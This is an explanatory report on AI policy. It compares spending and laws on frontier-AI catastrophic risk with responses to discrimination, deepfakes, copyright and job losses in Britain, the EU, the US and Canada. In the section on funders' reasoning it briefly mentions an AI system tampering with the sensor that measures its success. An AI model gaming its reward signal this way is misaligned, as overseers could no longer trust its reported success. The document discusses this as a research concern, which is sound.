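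The £120 million is the latest of several large sums for AISI. The government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute. The spending review of June 2025 gave it another £240 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). In total:

£100m + £240m + £120m = £460m.

This total adds up announcements, some of which cover future years. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the spending review's AI money is spread over about four years, which would give AISI an average of £60 million a year before the latest increase. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

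AISI's original remit also covered present harms. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four subjects for its tests: dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, and harm to privacy. AISI could in principle have tested both whether a model would help to make a nerve agent and whether it wrote worse references for women.

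That changed when the institute was renamed in February 2025. The department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and not on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. Later that month, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, justified the new direction in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), in which he put national security and protecting citizens from crime at the centre of the government's plans.

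The renaming is good evidence that ministers chose catastrophic risk over one particular near-term harm. They dropped the present harms that equality bodies deal with from AISI's work, but kept those that the police deal with. The same announcement created a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images.

Discrimination by AI still falls under existing law, which existing regulators enforce. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, has more than 1,000 staff and an income of roughly £80 million a year. It can demand information from companies and fine them up to £17.5 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. AISI has no comparable powers and tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a budget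 of about £17 million a year for most of the past decade. AISI's average of £60 million is about three and a half times as much.

Only a small part of either regulator's work concerns AI, so comparing whole budgets makes present harms look better funded than they are. It is fairer to compare money specifically for AI. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a consultation, the government promised £10 million to help all its regulators develop the skills and tools to deal with AI, a tenth of what it had already committed to AISI's predecessor. In 2023, the public funding agency UK Research and Innovation put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a group of universities that studies how to make AI trustworthy and fair. Britain therefore does fund research on near-term harms, but AISI's budget is several times larger.

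### Budgets outside Britain

Britain's spending on AISI is unusually high. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, about an eighth of AISI's yearly average under the 2025 spending review. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Center still tests frontier models.

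The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American laws against discrimination at work, received $455 million in the same fiscal year. That is more than 45 times as much, although nearly all of it went to cases unrelated to AI. A large budget also doesn't guarantee that an agency will pursue AI cases. In January 2025 the Commission removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website. In April President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that treats everyone alike still disadvantages one group. Biased hiring software usually discriminates this way, because its makers seldom program it to reject women or older applicants.

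The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and has more than 125 staff. It enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and also promotes European research and the use of AI. Only one of its five original units worked on safety, so not all of its spending should be counted as spending on catastrophic risk. To address present harms, each of the EU's 27 member states pays for a data protection authority. The Irish one, which supervises many of the American technology companies, had a budget of about €28 million in 2024. Europe therefore has far more officials dealing with data protection than with frontier models, although most of the data protection work does not involve AI.

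Canada comes closest to treating catastrophic risk and present harms equally. In *Securing Canada's AI advantage* (2024), the prime minister's office announced C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute and another C$50 million to retrain workers whose jobs AI might affect, including those in the creative industries. It also promised C$5.1 million for a commissioner to enforce a planned AI law, but the bill failed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Each C$50 million commitment was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion package, most of which was for computing power.

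These figures suggest that governments in general do not spend heavily on existential risk, although Britain spends far more on testing frontier models than the other countries considered here. The American and Canadian institutes have budgets comparable to that of a medium-sized charity. The regulators that handle present harms are usually larger and nearly always have stronger powers.

### The laws compared

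Laws follow a different pattern from budgets. The table's middle column lists rules aimed mainly at developers of the most capable models, and the right-hand column gives examples of rules on near-term harms. The table omits copyright and job losses because legislators have treated them differently from discrimination and deepfakes.

| Place | Frontier or general-purpose models | Discrimination, deepfakes and similar harms |
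|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Bans on some uses since February 2025; ban on AI-made intimate imagery from December 2026; duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Britain | No statute | Data protection and equality law; offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults, since February 2026 |
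| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026; SB 813 on independent assessment | Rules on automated hiring decisions since October 2025; several deepfake laws |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York City's bias audits for hiring software, since 2023 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Ban on discriminatory use of AI by employers, since January 2026 |
| US federal government | No statute; voluntary accord of September 2026 | Take It Down Act on intimate images, with duties for platforms since May 2026 |

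The EU is the best example for people who say that legislators put catastrophic risk first. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. All of them must document their models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs exceed.

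On the same day, companies were supposed to start following the Act's rules for many high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. The rules require companies to check the data behind such software and to keep a person able to overrule it. But an amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. It moved these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the largest models still faced enforcement on schedule, while employers with biased hiring software got another 16 months before the rules applied to them.

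The Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. That may well be true, and the delay alone doesn't show indifference to discrimination. Rejected borrowers also have some protection in the meantime, because EU data protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by computer and gives people the right to contest many of them. The Omnibus also bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, a year before the postponed duties take effect. European legislators moved quickly on a near-term harm when the wrong was obvious and a simple prohibition would do, but more slowly where companies would have to change how they build and check products.

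The Act's rules for general-purpose AI also cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. They include duties on copyright and training data, and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights as well as public safety. A developer could therefore have to address large-scale discrimination under rules that most people associate with catastrophe.

American states have passed laws on both kinds of harm. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It treats a risk as catastrophic if it could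 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, which includes incidents far smaller than human extinction.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). California's SB 813 centres on independent organisations that assess models and their developers' precautions. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier developers.

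States have passed more laws on present harms. By mid-2025, 47 states had passed laws on deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Many of these laws forbid fake sexual images or deceptive election videos. Fewer laws address discrimination by AI. Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate since January 2026. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering discrimination in jobs, housing, lending and other services, but its legislators later postponed the start from February to June 2026.

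The number of laws is a poor measure of how demanding they are. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing and follow their own published plans. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk or require anyone to approve a model before its release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. By contrast, someone who makes a sexual deepfake can go to prison in many states, and an Illinois employer can't comply with the ban on discrimination just by disclosing that its software is biased.

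The frontier laws also bind very few companies, perhaps a dozen at most, whereas Colorado's law would have affected banks, landlords, hospitals and employers across the state. This may be partly why the frontier laws stayed on schedule while broader laws were delayed. Deepfake laws also impose few costs on ordinary businesses, and legislators passed them quickly. The difference in cost explains the American record at least as well as a preference for regulating remote risks over present ones.

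The British government has announced £460 million for AISI since 2023, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). British law does more about present harms. A developer has more binding duties over an applicant's personal data than over a model that might escape its control, and creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026.

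### The American federal government

The US federal government is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that existential risk gets priority. On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He said his worry was that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year. That week, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

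His administration has addressed extreme risks to some extent. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. Britain similarly took bias out of AISI's remit, but the United States spent much less on the security work that remained.

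On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and the government cannot fine a company under it. This makes it a weaker response to catastrophic risk than SB 53, which lets California's attorney general seek penalties.

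The accord shows that the White House pays some attention to the subject. On 25 September the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). An appointment alone gives the government no new power over developers, but the Federal Trade Commission can already demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. One of its officials confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants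 including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Congress's clearest law about a harm from AI addresses a present one. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. No federal law addresses the risk that an AI laboratory will lose control of a model, so the only safeguards are the companies' promises and the laws of a few states.

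Those state laws may not be secure either. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. In it, he criticised Colorado's law on discrimination. A federal law could also remove the duties that California and New York have placed on frontier developers, so the administration's opposition to state regulation threatens protection against both present and catastrophic harms.

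## Copyright and job losses: what has been done and what has been left undone

Authors and workers both complain that governments have left them to deal with the AI industry on their own. Authors can sue under existing copyright law, and one developer has agreed to pay them $1.5 billion. Workers who lose a job to AI, or are never hired because of it, usually have no legal claim, and economists still disagree about how many such workers there are.

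### The copyright question

Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting it to get better at predicting the next word. This requires copying the text, and copyright normally lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. The legal question is whether this copying needs permission even if the finished model never reproduces a sentence of the original. The model's output is a separate legal issue, so a court could find that a company trained its model lawfully on a newspaper's archive and still make it pay because its chatbot reproduced whole articles.

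Anthropic has given two reasons why developers shouldn't need permission to train on copyrighted works, according to Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI*. It told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training analyses statistical relationships between words, which has nothing to do with a work's expressive purpose. When music publishers sued, it added that no developer could gather enough text by negotiating individual licences, "at any price". Creators reply that they can't find out which works developers have used, have no practical way to stop that use, and then have to compete with the resulting products. The second reason would be weaker if one organisation could license many owners' works at once, as happens when radio stations pay for music.

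### American lawsuits

American judges decide such cases under fair use. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

The first two judges to rule on generative AI both found for the developer on training, in June 2025, but for different reasons. William Alsup, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, compared their complaint about competition from AI to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected that comparison because a model can produce competing books far faster than schoolchildren could. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, and ruled for Meta only because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm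 to their sales. Authors with better evidence might therefore win before a judge who shares his view. A third judge had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool, but that tool did not generate text.

Alsup's ruling was also the origin of the $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them. American law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. The authors' claim covered roughly 500,000 works, so the possible range was

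500,000 × $750 = $375 million to 500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion.

Anthropic settled for about $3,000 per work, and Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The total payment is more than two and a half times what Manifund's funders gave to AI safety that year, but a comparison of only grants and research budgets would leave it out. Developers also buy licences. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

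The settlement does not establish that training requires permission, and it helps only some creators. Authors get a share if their books were in the pirate libraries and they had registered the copyright in time, but illustrators whose pictures a developer collected from the open web do not. Many others are still suing. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over generative AI, including eight in which he is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

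### The US government's brief

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI. The government uses these briefs to advise courts on cases to which it isn't a party. This was apparently its first intervention in the dispute over AI training, and the judge is free to ignore it, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*.

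The department asked the court to judge training separately from what a chatbot produces, and to treat training on its own as fair use. Publishers could still sue over answers that reproduce their articles. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government also warned on policy grounds that compulsory licences could slow American developers, strengthen foreign competitors and leave the market to companies rich enough to pay. The warning about rich companies has some merit, since very few start-ups could have afforded Anthropic's settlement.

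The *Times* accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" and said that developers simply need to pay fairly for what they use, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. However, Sag, an independent copyright scholar, concludes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the government "mostly gets it right".

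The government's own Copyright Office had been more cautious. In May 2025 it concluded that the answer depends on the facts of each case, including where the developer got the works, what the model produces, and whether owners already sell licences for such use. Soon afterwards the administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order that keeps her in post while the courts decide whether the administration could remove her.

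Congress has left copyright to the courts, but the administration has told the courts which side should win, citing national security, prosperity and scientific progress. Trump has also said that he isn't worried about extinction, so it would be hard to argue that his administration neglected creators because it was busy with existential risk.

### The European Union's opt-out

European legislators dealt with part of the copyright question before ChatGPT existed. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining, in which software copies large numbers of works to look for patterns, unless the copyright owner has opted out. Researchers at universities and similar bodies may mine works they can lawfully access even if the owner has opted out.

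The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary need not name every work, so a novelist may still be unable to tell whether a developer copied her book. But the Commission can fine developers who don't publish one, and neither Britain nor the American federal government has imposed any legal duty to disclose training content.

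An opt-out also leaves the work to the copyright owner. A photographer may have to reserve her rights on every website that carries her pictures, and she can't withdraw a picture from a model that has already been trained on it. Courts are still deciding how far the exception goes. In November 2025 a Munich court held that it did not protect OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

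Europe and the United States could end up with contradictory rules for the same model. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American brief with Recital 106 of the AI Act, which says that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should follow EU copyright rules, wherever the training took place. A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't create a duty by itself, so the Commission or a court would have to give it practical effect.

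### Britain's decision to wait

British law has no general exception for commercial data mining, so a company that copies copyrighted works in Britain to train a commercial model normally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed to allow such copying unless the copyright holder opted out, as EU law does. More than 10,000 people responded to its consultation and 3% of them supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Meanwhile the House of Lords repeatedly tried to amend a data bill to make developers disclose what they trained on. The government defeated the amendments but accepted a duty to report on the subject.

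In the report, published on 18 March 2026, ministers said that the opt-out was no longer their preferred option, but they didn't choose another. Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?* calls this a "wait and see" approach, in which licensing can develop while officials watch what other countries do. The government said there were significant gaps in the evidence about how copyright affects AI development. Creators and developers also disagreed about almost everything, and nobody had built reliable technical tools for opting out.

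Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, told Computer Weekly that the government was "simply declining to make a decision". A Lords committee had already argued that the existing law needed no reform. *UK Lords warn of AI impact on creative industries* (Mann, 2026) reports that the committee blamed widespread unlicensed use and secrecy about training data, which leaves copyright owners unable to enforce their rights. The committee wanted a legal duty of transparency and a final decision within a year.

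Edward Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for the same duty. The government replied in August 2026 that transparency can help copyright owners assert their rights, but it was still studying which information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide. By October it was unclear even which minister was responsible. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture, asked in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) which department now led on the subject, and when a consultation on digital replicas of performers, due that summer, would begin.

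Developers have also complained about the delay. Oliver Howley, a lawyer who advises technology companies, says in Mondaq's *Q&A* that the report favours creators, because anyone who wants to train a model in Britain must clear the rights first. He thinks this is impossible for the hundreds of billions of word fragments that a large model may need, and says some developers already consider the legal uncertainty when deciding where to invest.

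Waiting favours creators on paper, since British copyright law is strict, but they get little practical benefit because the law hardly applies to models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London and had to drop its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy.

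If ministers don't know how a copyright exception would affect either industry, it is sensible not to legislate for one. That uncertainty is a weaker reason for postponing disclosure, because developers could say what they used before anyone decides whether they have to pay for it.

### The evidence on job losses

With copyright, nobody seriously doubts that developers copied the works. With jobs, the facts themselves are in dispute.

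The best-known evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who use American payroll records from the company ADP. They follow firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026 and employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing the first result by the second gives

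0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This does not mean that 19% of these young people were fired. Employers mainly hired fewer of them, and the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs actually went down. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

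AI is a plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid, and the gap grew from 15% to 19% in a year, long after interest rates had peaked. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers was about 18 percentage points. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halved it to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The researchers note that education might be part of how AI reduces young workers' employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education would hide some of the real effect. *No Widespread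 Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their results, says the patterns are descriptive and not estimates of what AI caused.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) put much of the blame on remote work. A manager finds it harder to supervise and teach a beginner over video calls, so a firm that has gone remote has a reason to hire experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both counts and electricians near the bottom. Researchers who measure only exposure to AI could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

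To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often vanished. They also found a similar shift away from juniors in firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs.

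This doesn't rule out AI as a cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their calculation, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two teams also measure different things, since one counts young people in work and the other measures the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they say that AI may have other strong effects on work. Either cause could be important, and nobody has yet convincingly measured how much each contributes.

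Others find no sign of AI in the unemployment figures. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment rate in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the official American household survey for June, July and August. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or for young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment but did not change the conclusion. Entry-level office jobs could still have been lost, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed.

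Causes other than AI may explain some of the difficulty young workers have had finding jobs. The economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment had also risen over three years among young workers without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

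Results from other countries are just as mixed. Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The same article reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member states. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that in France, the credit insurer Coface and a research partner found fewer vacancies than expected in exposed occupations, but the shortfall was about as large for experienced workers as for beginners. That fits poorly with the American finding that only the young are affected. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had fallen more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in those AI could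 most easily take over, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

Young people are probably finding it harder to get into some kinds of office work, and AI may well be part of the reason. There is no good evidence yet that AI has caused mass unemployment anywhere.

### What governments have done about work

Most of the new rules govern how employers use AI on their workers. Others require firms or governments to collect information about job losses. Only a few measures would help people who have lost their jobs.

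| Aim | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control how employers use AI | California's SB 947 on firing and discipline | From July 2027 |
| Control how employers use AI | California's AB 1883 on monitoring emotions and nerve activity | From January 2027 |
| Find out about job losses | California's SB 951 on layoff notices | From January 2027 |
| Find out about job losses | US Senate bill on quarterly reports of AI layoffs | Introduced in November 2025 |
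| Find out about job losses | British AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years |
| Help workers change jobs | Canadian retraining programme | C$50 million announced in 2024 |

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", goes somewhat further than banning firing by AI alone, which is how it is often described. If an employer relies primarily on a computer's output to dismiss or discipline someone, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the information behind the output or other support such as personnel records or interviews, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The employer must also tell the worker that it used such a system and, if she asks, give her a description of the data about her.

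None of this stops an employer from replacing people with AI. Suppose an insurer uses software to pick out its least productive claims handler and fire him. SB 947 would protect him from a careless decision. If the insurer instead replaces the whole department with a system that handles claims, the law gives the staff very little protection, because nobody relied on a computer's judgement of them. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* makes the same distinction.

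SB 951 would apply to that insurer if the closure were large enough to require notice under existing state law. The notice would have to list the affected jobs, describe the functions being automated and be labeled at the top as a "technology displacement". The insurer could still go ahead with the closure and would owe the staff no extra money. The US Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs due to AI to the Labor Department every quarter.

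A register of layoffs may also miss most of the problem. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, AI reduces employment mainly because firms hire fewer beginners, and layoff notices don't record jobs that were never filled. The Hawley–Warner bill would at least cover positions that companies chose not to fill because of AI. SB 947 also excludes hiring, although California already has separate rules on discrimination by hiring software.

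Data protection law gives British workers some safeguards against important decisions made entirely by computer, including the right to ask for a person to intervene. Ministers have responded to job losses mainly by paying for research and for training in how to use AI. In January 2026 they said they would offer this training to 10 million workers by 2030. The training is likely to help people who keep their jobs more than those who lose them. Britain's £23 million for economic research is about an eighth of the $250 million that the OpenAI Foundation initially set aside for economic disruption.

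### Retraining, insurance and taxes

Governments already have models for helping displaced workers directly. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining, extended income support, and offered some older workers wage insurance. A worker who had earned $45,000 a year and found a new job at $37,000 could get half of the $8,000 difference for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. The programme was not designed for jobs lost to software, and Congress let it lapse for new groups of workers in 2022.

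A tax on automation could raise money or discourage companies from replacing workers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies, and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers might pay a small percentage of their revenue from each use of a model. Such a tax would be difficult to design because ordinary software like spreadsheets also replaces clerical work, and it could discourage uses of AI that make everybody better off. The White House's July 2025 action plan instead proposed using existing funds to retrain workers and creating a research hub to study the labour market.

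Uncertainty about why firms are hiring fewer beginners is the best argument for waiting. If the cause is remote work, a tax on AI would do nothing for young people, whereas better mentoring might. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* therefore gives priority to better data on how firms use AI. But the uncertainty isn't a reason to postpone every kind of help. Unemployment insurance pays people whether they lost their jobs to automation, a recession or bad management, so a government could make it more generous before economists settle the dispute.

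California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a No Robo Bosses bill in October 2025. It would have regulated AI systems used in hiring and promotion as well as firing, and would have covered independent contractors as well as employees. Newsom agreed that careless use of such systems can hurt workers, but objected to requiring notices for "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy rules would work. The bill's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, disagreed but proposed a narrower version, which Newsom signed less than a year after the veto. Newsom said that California had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*).

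After a year's delay, the unions accepted a narrower and weaker law. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, said in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that the new laws showed the country how to put guardrails on AI at work. From July 2027, employees whom software wrongly marks down as lazy will have a remedy, but those whose jobs the software takes over will still have to rely on the support the state offers any unemployed person.

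## The argument from the size and neglect of the risk

The foundations that pay for most outside research on AI safety chose the subject by comparing it with other causes, such as malaria and the welfare of farm animals. They claim that another dollar does more good when it helps to prevent a catastrophe, because the stakes are so high and so few people pay for the work. They don't say that lost jobs or unlicensed copying are unimportant.

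### How the funders chose

Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an early and unusually full statement of this reasoning. He wrote it in 2016, when he led Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), which judged possible causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Grantmakers explaining the same test in the Stanford Social Innovation Review defined importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already gets for its size, and tractability is how much progress more effort would bring.

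Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He worried that terrorists or dictators might misuse it, and that a very capable system might pursue a badly specified goal until it caused a global disaster. He didn't think such an accident was likely, but the possible damage was so great that he wanted to work on it anyway. He knew of no large private funder concerned with these risks except Elon Musk, who was then funding OpenAI. He worried most about whether the problem was tractable, because so little was known about the technology. He became more optimistic partly because researchers could already study simpler versions of the problem, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the sensor that measures its success.

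He also considered job losses and tentatively ranked them lower. He expected automation to come gradually, so societies could respond along the way. He also thought the worst case was less extreme and the subject somewhat less neglected.

The first two reasons still seem fairly sound. Economists disagree about whether job losses have begun, and people would survive even mass unemployment and could respond to it. The third is now doubtful, at least among private donors, who will probably give several times more to AI safety in 2026 than to workers, creators and communities affected by AI. Governments do spend heavily on unemployment pay and retraining, so whether the third reason holds depends on whether that spending counts as work on AI. Karnofsky himself wrote that the ranking could easily change.

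Coefficient applies the same preference to law. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen write that proposed rules on "smaller-scale harms" often seem to them "overly restrictive", and that they are typically sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks. They expect AI to do mostly good, so they count it against a rule if it slows AI down. They do value proposals for binding rules on large developers, including California's SB 53. But campaigns for laws on hiring software or training data are unlikely to get much help from Coefficient, the largest funder in the field.

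### The arithmetic

People who use the three criteria often combine them in a formula:

good done per extra dollar = size of the problem × share solved per unit of effort × extra effort a dollar adds

The last term accounts for neglectedness by measuring new effort as a proportion of existing effort. A $1 million donation increases the effort by 10% in a field with a budget of $10 million, but by only 0.1% in a field with $1 billion. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a huge and neglected problem still scores zero if nobody can make progress on it. Cari Tuna made a similar point in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, when she said that people may be neglecting a problem because it is hard.

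Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $1 billion of safety research lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability. With 8 billion people alive, that is

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives, at $1 billion ÷ 80,000 = $12,500 each.

If the same research lowers the risk by a hundred times less, it saves only 800 expected lives, at $1.25 million each. Now suppose that another $1 billion programme, also invented, spares 100,000 workers a loss of $20,000 each. Its benefit is

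100,000 × $20,000 = $2 billion.

An evaluator could check the second programme by comparing the workers' later earnings with those of similar people who got no help, but could not tell a one-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of extinction from one a hundred times smaller, or from none.

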